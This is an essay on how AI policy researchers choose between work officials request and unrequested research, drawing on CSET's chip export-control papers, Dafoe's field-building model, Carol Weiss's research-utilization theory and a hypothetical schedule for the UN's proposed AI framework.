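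Think tanks usually report citations, testimony and laws that resemble their recommendations. CSET, for instance, says its findings on semiconductors went into the CHIPS for America Act, which Congress passed as part of the 2021 defence bill. CSET's experts had advised Congress on the act at its request, so some influence is likely. But chip companies also wanted government support, and Congress might have passed the same law without CSET.

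Such records are weak evidence of causation because the organisation chooses what to list and seldom includes projects that changed nothing. An official may also cite a report to defend a decision she has already made. Good timing makes the problem worse, because a think tank that studies imminent decisions will often see one made soon after it publishes, whether or not anyone read its work. The records can also leave out real influence because, as Brundage warns, people in policy seldom get fair credit.

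A researcher can get better evidence of whether her answer influenced an official if, before delivering it, she writes down what she expects the official to do without it. Afterwards, she can compare drafts of the rule and look for a number or phrase that came from her work. She can also ask both the official and someone who advised the other side what changed.

A comparison group gives stronger evidence. If forty congressional offices want a briefing, a think tank could choose at random which twenty get it first, then compare the amendments and hearing questions of the two groups. This won't work for a decision that happens only once.

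### A schedule for the UN's proposed AI framework

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post. He wanted the framework to include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

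The deadline binds no government, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The day after his call, he told the Security Council to build cooperation through two existing bodies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). One is a scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

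Suppose a researcher wants to help the delegation of Barbados, which co-hosted the summit where Guterres spoke. Her question is which existing institutions could test advanced models for countries that cannot do it themselves. The illustrative schedule below works backwards from the end of Guterres's year. It assumes that the next Dialogue takes place in New York in early May 2027 and that governments then start drafting.

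| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2027 | Governments agree on the framework |
| September and October 2027 | Governments bargain over wording, and the researcher answers narrow questions within a day or two |
| 1 July 2027 | A first full draft circulates, after which new options are hard to add |
| Early May 2027 | Governments use the Dialogue to say what the framework should contain |
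| 12 April 2027 | The delegation receives a two-page memo with a suggested paragraph for the framework, and a briefing |
| 15 March 2027 | Reviewers receive the draft findings |
| 18 January 2027 | The researcher decides whether to go ahead |
| 7 December 2026 | She starts asking the delegation what it needs |

Sending the memo in April gives the delegation about three weeks to consult ministers at home. Even with a one-year deadline, that leaves only eight weeks for the main research, from 18 January to 15 March. In that time she could compare institutions' legal powers, budgets and access to models, but not run a new testing programme. A longer report could follow in June, before the first draft circulates.

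The January decision matters because the framework may never get that far. Al Jazeera's article describes international regulation as distant while the United States and China compete over AI. If neither the new Secretary-General nor any government has taken up the deadline by January, the researcher should pause the April memo. She could keep her notes on the institutions for a later request and spend the eight weeks on another question.

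## When to work on questions nobody in government is asking

The researcher in the UN example has only eight weeks for her main study, partly because she waits to hear what a delegation needs. Some questions take years to answer, so if a government first asks one during a negotiation, the answer will come too late.

Some researchers start work on a question before policymakers ask it. They may do agenda-setting research, which is meant to get policymakers to take up the question. They may also do foundational research, which develops the basic concepts, facts or methods that later policy analysis will need, even if nobody has a use for them yet.

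### What research produces besides answers

In *AI Governance* (2020), GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, argues that most of the value of research in his field lies outside the papers. He starts from the decisions that company heads, generals, diplomats and others will one day make about AI, and considers research useful if it helps them decide well.

In what Dafoe calls the *product model*, the value of research lies in a written answer to a specific question. The model suits vaccine research, where everyone knows in advance what the product should do. For AI governance he prefers a *field-building model*, and he guesses that about 80% of the value comes from things other than the written answer. Research draws in experts from other disciplines, makes researchers more competent and gives authority to people who think carefully about long-term risks. It also widens the field's network and gives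 senior people a way to train junior ones and place them in jobs.

His main example is the international control of AI. He expects any blueprint written many years ahead to fail, because it would depend on details nobody can foresee. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But when governments tried to agree on controlling the bomb in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, Soviet-American bargaining, the technology of making bombs, and the personalities of a few negotiators, so nobody could have written the right plan in 1913. Dafoe concludes that the world needs experts on many subjects who can adapt what they know to the situation, and whom the people in power already trust.

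The 80% figure is a guess from when the field was new. Dafoe also accepts that the product model fits better once a problem is clear and urgent and needs a written solution. Some AI problems have reached that stage since 2020, including the antitrust question now before Congress.

His argument also supports self-directed topics less than it first appears to, because a researcher who answers an official's question gains competence too, and is more likely than one working alone to gain the official's trust. But officials' questions cover only part of what the field may need. Few officials were asking about international control of AI in 2020, so a field that followed their questions would have trained few experts on it.

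### How research changes officials' thinking

Carol Weiss, a scholar who worked extensively with the US government, doubted that research often changes decisions, even when it is commissioned. Her 1979 article describes seven ways of using research, according to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. In the *problem-solving model*, a study supplies information that a decision-maker lacks. In the *enlightenment model*, ideas from many studies slowly spread among officials and the public, changing how they see a problem.

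Weiss called the hope that commissioned studies will solve problems "wildly optimistic" because so much has to go right at once. Officials with the power to decide must face a well-defined decision that depends partly on information, and someone must know which information they lack. The study has to fit their circumstances, reach clear and well-supported findings, and arrive while they are deciding. They also have to understand it, and it must not threaten strong political interests.

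A demand-driven researcher can arrange several of these conditions, including the timing and the fit, but cannot make the evidence clear-cut or remove the political interests. Weiss thought that the few studies with a direct effect usually influenced narrow, low-level decisions, and that most of the rest had no visible effect.

Later scholars largely agreed with her, according to the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012). Direct use happens, as when the United States divides seats in Congress by applying a formula to the census, but it is rare. Of the $670 billion the government spent on non-military discretionary programmes in 2011, about $1.2 billion, or less than 0.2%, went to programmes that had to show evidence of their effectiveness.

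The trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration in Congress also fits Weiss's view, since participating offices came to value research more for understanding issues but no more for deciding policy. Even research that policymakers request may therefore influence them mostly through what Weiss called enlightenment, by shaping how they understand issues.

Researchers still can't publish whatever interests them and trust good ideas to spread. Weiss warned that wrong ideas spread the same way, that sensational findings crowd out important ones, and that advocates of almost any policy can find a study to support it. The inflated estimate of China's AI spending that CSET corrected in 2019 had spread around Washington even though nobody commissioned it.

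### When there is no time to start

After a serious AI accident, officials might want a plan within weeks, so they would have to rely on whatever researchers had already prepared, including proposals that no official wants today.

Preparing for a crisis seems to conflict with Dafoe's warning about blueprints. Researchers can reduce the conflict by preparing parts instead of a whole plan. For example, a reliable way to check how many AI chips a data centre contains could be useful for a treaty, a licensing rule or an emergency order.

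Very fast AI progress could create the same shortage of time without an accident. In *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner and Schneider discussed in 2025 a scenario in which automated researchers make ten years of progress in six months. Toner said governments would not then have time to appoint a commission, wait for its findings and have legislators discuss them before events moved on. This scenario was not her best guess, and she thought AI might well remain "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, which would slow progress and give governments time to adapt.

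Some forecasters now expect the faster scenario. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Partly because of this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many sceptics remain.

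If the forecast is right, there is more reason to prepare answers in advance, but unrequested projects would need to produce something usable within months. A two-year study begun in December 2026 would appear at the end of 2028, perhaps a year after the events it was meant to inform.

### The semiconductor case

CSET's work on chipmaking equipment is a good test of these arguments because no agency commissioned it and export controls followed. Governments have used equipment controls to stop China from buying the machines that make advanced chips, and chip controls to stop it from buying the finished chips. CSET's research was mainly about the machines.

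Toner told 80,000 Hours that the centre began in 2019 by studying what AI progress depends on, including talent, data and computing power. That December, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified photolithography as the main choke point in China's supply of AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost more than $100 million each. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon were the only suppliers of the next best type, immersion machines.

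Chipmakers describe each generation of chips by a size in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Khan estimated that without foreign lithography and other advanced tools, Chinese factories could eventually make 90-nanometre chips at best. Leading AI chips were usually at 16 nanometres or below. He expected China to need at least a decade to replace the foreign equipment.

Khan explained in an endnote how governments could restrict these exports. The United States already required licences to export advanced lithography tools, and an international agreement also listed them, but governments often granted the licences. Officials could instead refuse most or all applications for China by default, a policy called presumptive denial that they already applied to many companies, including Huawei. If the Dutch would not take part, the United States and Japan could restrict other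 tools, such as those that deposit thin layers of material on a chip. Khan also warned that controls would cost equipment makers revenue, might push them to move abroad, and could provoke China to retaliate.

CSET's researchers then developed the argument in longer papers. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, April 2020) argued for denying China the equipment. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, January 2021) described each part of the chain and where the United States and its allies had most leverage. A companion brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, recommended presumptive denial for EUV and immersion machines.

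In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Deposition tools were an early target, according to ETO's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Dutch equipment controls took effect in January 2024, and by April American officials were pressing the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing machines sold earlier, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls* (2024).

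### What each side can claim from it

Supporters of self-directed research can point out that lithography bored the policymakers who might have requested the work. A contractor paid for one study at a time would have struggled to keep Khan on the subject until 2021. He also used academic theory that no agency had ordered. In his notes, he cites Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding on what makes goods strategically important, and Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how states use their control of international networks to cut off rivals.

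Defenders of demand-driven research can reply that Khan worked much as they recommend. He found a power that officials already had and told them how to use it differently. His first brief appeared within a year of CSET's founding and was only about four pages long, excluding notes.

Part of the government was already interested. From late 2018 to mid-2019, officials including Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch to block the first EUV sale to China, according to eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*. White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the Dutch prime minister, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

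This lobbying makes it hard to credit CSET with the controls. Fortune attributes the end of EUV sales to American rules imposed in 2019. eeNews Europe says the licence was a Dutch decision, because the machines contained too few American parts for the US government to block their sale. Either way, Khan's papers came too late to have started the effort. They may have influenced the later controls on other equipment, but the government had its own intelligence and motives.

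CSET may also have influenced the controls through its people. Matheny, its founding director, later led policymaking on technology and national security in the Biden White House. If his move mattered more than the papers, the case supports Dafoe's field-building model, but nobody can tell what the White House would have done without him.

The case is even weaker evidence about chip controls. Khan wanted China to remain dependent on imported chips, and chip controls cut off some of those imports. Toner told 80,000 Hours that an export control should be judged by what the buyer will do instead. A country that cannot buy light bulbs from one supplier will buy them from another, but only one company makes EUV machines. She thinks equipment controls are straightforward to justify and sees more trade-offs in controlling chips.

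Toner was less happy with what happened after the equipment controls became law. In 2025 she said governments had not implemented them particularly well or rigorously while the debate moved to chips. Officials had granted many licences that puzzled her better-informed colleagues. Khan had identified frequent licensing as a weakness six years earlier, so this problem remained even if CSET helped to bring about the controls.

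Officials routinely decide which licences to refuse, and researchers could help by answering their questions. CSET did something similar when the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment abroad. Toner told Schneider that CSET staff asked officials how they would implement the limits and whether they had the information to do so.

### Unrequested work that goes nowhere

Even a clear success for CSET would be weak evidence about unrequested research in general, because few organisations publish their failures. People remember early RAND for thinkers such as Thomas Schelling, and thirty-two Nobel laureates have spent time there. But Matheny told Schneider that when he read RAND staff memos from the 1940s and 1950s, he found many people who felt they were "just turning the crank" on analysis that wouldn't be very relevant.

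It is also hard to get officials to use unrequested work, because they have set aside no time to read it. Weiss thought most commissioned studies had no visible effect either, so her doubts do not settle the comparison between commissioned and unrequested work.

Unrequested studies can be worth funding despite a low success rate if their successes are important enough. Suppose one requested study in five affects a decision, compared with one unrequested study in fifty. If the studies cost the same, a successful unrequested study would have to be worth ten times as much as a successful requested one for the two kinds to be equally good investments. Nobody has good figures for either rate, and a donor who assumes that some unrequested study will prevent a catastrophe can justify funding almost any number of them.

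Researchers also misjudge what officials will need. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that AI experts, skilled forecasters and he himself had mostly expected too little. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Lifland and colleagues expected faster progress than most, but less than three months before their November forecast, even their most aggressive model gave the present speed-up less than a 4% chance.

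These errors make long-range plans less reliable, but they aren't a reason to wait for officials to ask. Most of the forecasts predicted developments later than they happened, so researchers who relied on them would have prepared too late, and officials who did the same would have asked too late.

### Dividing the effort

Most organisations need some of both kinds of work. Brundage divides his thinking between two questions. "What's next?" is about making the most of the present, for instance by learning about the effects of current models and the risks of the next ones. "What's missing?" is about how the limits and possibilities of AI policy could or should change. As a manager, he thought about the right mix but did not prescribe one.

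Officials can help a researcher with the first question, but for the second she needs another way to choose topics. GovAI planned to work back from desirable outcomes such as an effective AI treaty. The researcher asks what would have to be true for the outcome to happen, then repeats the question until she reaches something she can study now. For example, countries will probably not sign a strict treaty unless they can detect cheating. To do that, they may need to know where large numbers of AI chips are, so she could study how inspectors would count them.

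This gives her a reason for choosing the topic, but each step could be wrong, and the more steps there are, the less likely they are all to be right. GovAI's policy team limited the risk by choosing a handful of bets at a time and planning to review which were most fruitful. Its first bets were on computing power, the internal governance of AI companies, and AI regulation. For the review to be fair, the team should write down at the start who might use each project and by when, and keep failed projects on the list.

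RAND divides fellows' time more exactly in its Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. Fellows choose how to spend about 80% of their time and do policy analysis for policymakers in the other 20%. Matheny told Schneider that this lets fellows study what they want and work with senior officials, such as an assistant secretary of defence.

Other organisations should not simply copy the 80:20 split. It applies to fellows, and RAND tells applicants for its ordinary research jobs that they will mostly do policy analysis. Matheny described the freedom RAND gave its early researchers as partly "a way to get people in the door". Giving researchers a lot of time for their own questions may help with recruitment and training without being the best way to influence policy.

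The right share depends on the problem and on who is doing the work:

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An official will decide within months, and the answer depends on facts | Requested work | The research has a reader and a use |
| The researcher does not know which agency can do what | Requested work | Officials will correct her early |
| The answer takes longer to produce than officials will be able to wait | Unrequested work | Someone has to start before the policy window opens |
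| No agency is responsible, or the answer would embarrass the one that is | Unrequested work | Nobody is likely to ask |
| Several possible decisions would need the same facts or methods | Unrequested work | The work is useful even if the forecast is partly wrong |

Funding can overrule all of this, because a contractor can do little unrequested work unless a donor pays for it.

An organisation can also wait until there is enough evidence to study a future problem. In 2025 CSET was hiring someone to work on the most advanced AI, although most of its staff did not expect human-level AI soon. Toner told Schneider that the gap between existing systems and the hypothetical ones people worried about had narrowed over the previous two years. CSET could now test current models and extrapolate from them, which suited its usual methods better than speculation.

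A researcher working alone could start mostly with work that officials request, which teaches her what they can do and introduces her to people who may later read her unrequested work. As she gains experience, she could reserve a day or two a week for a question of her own. She should write a short version of that work within a few months, as Khan did, and show it to someone who could use it before committing another year to the question.
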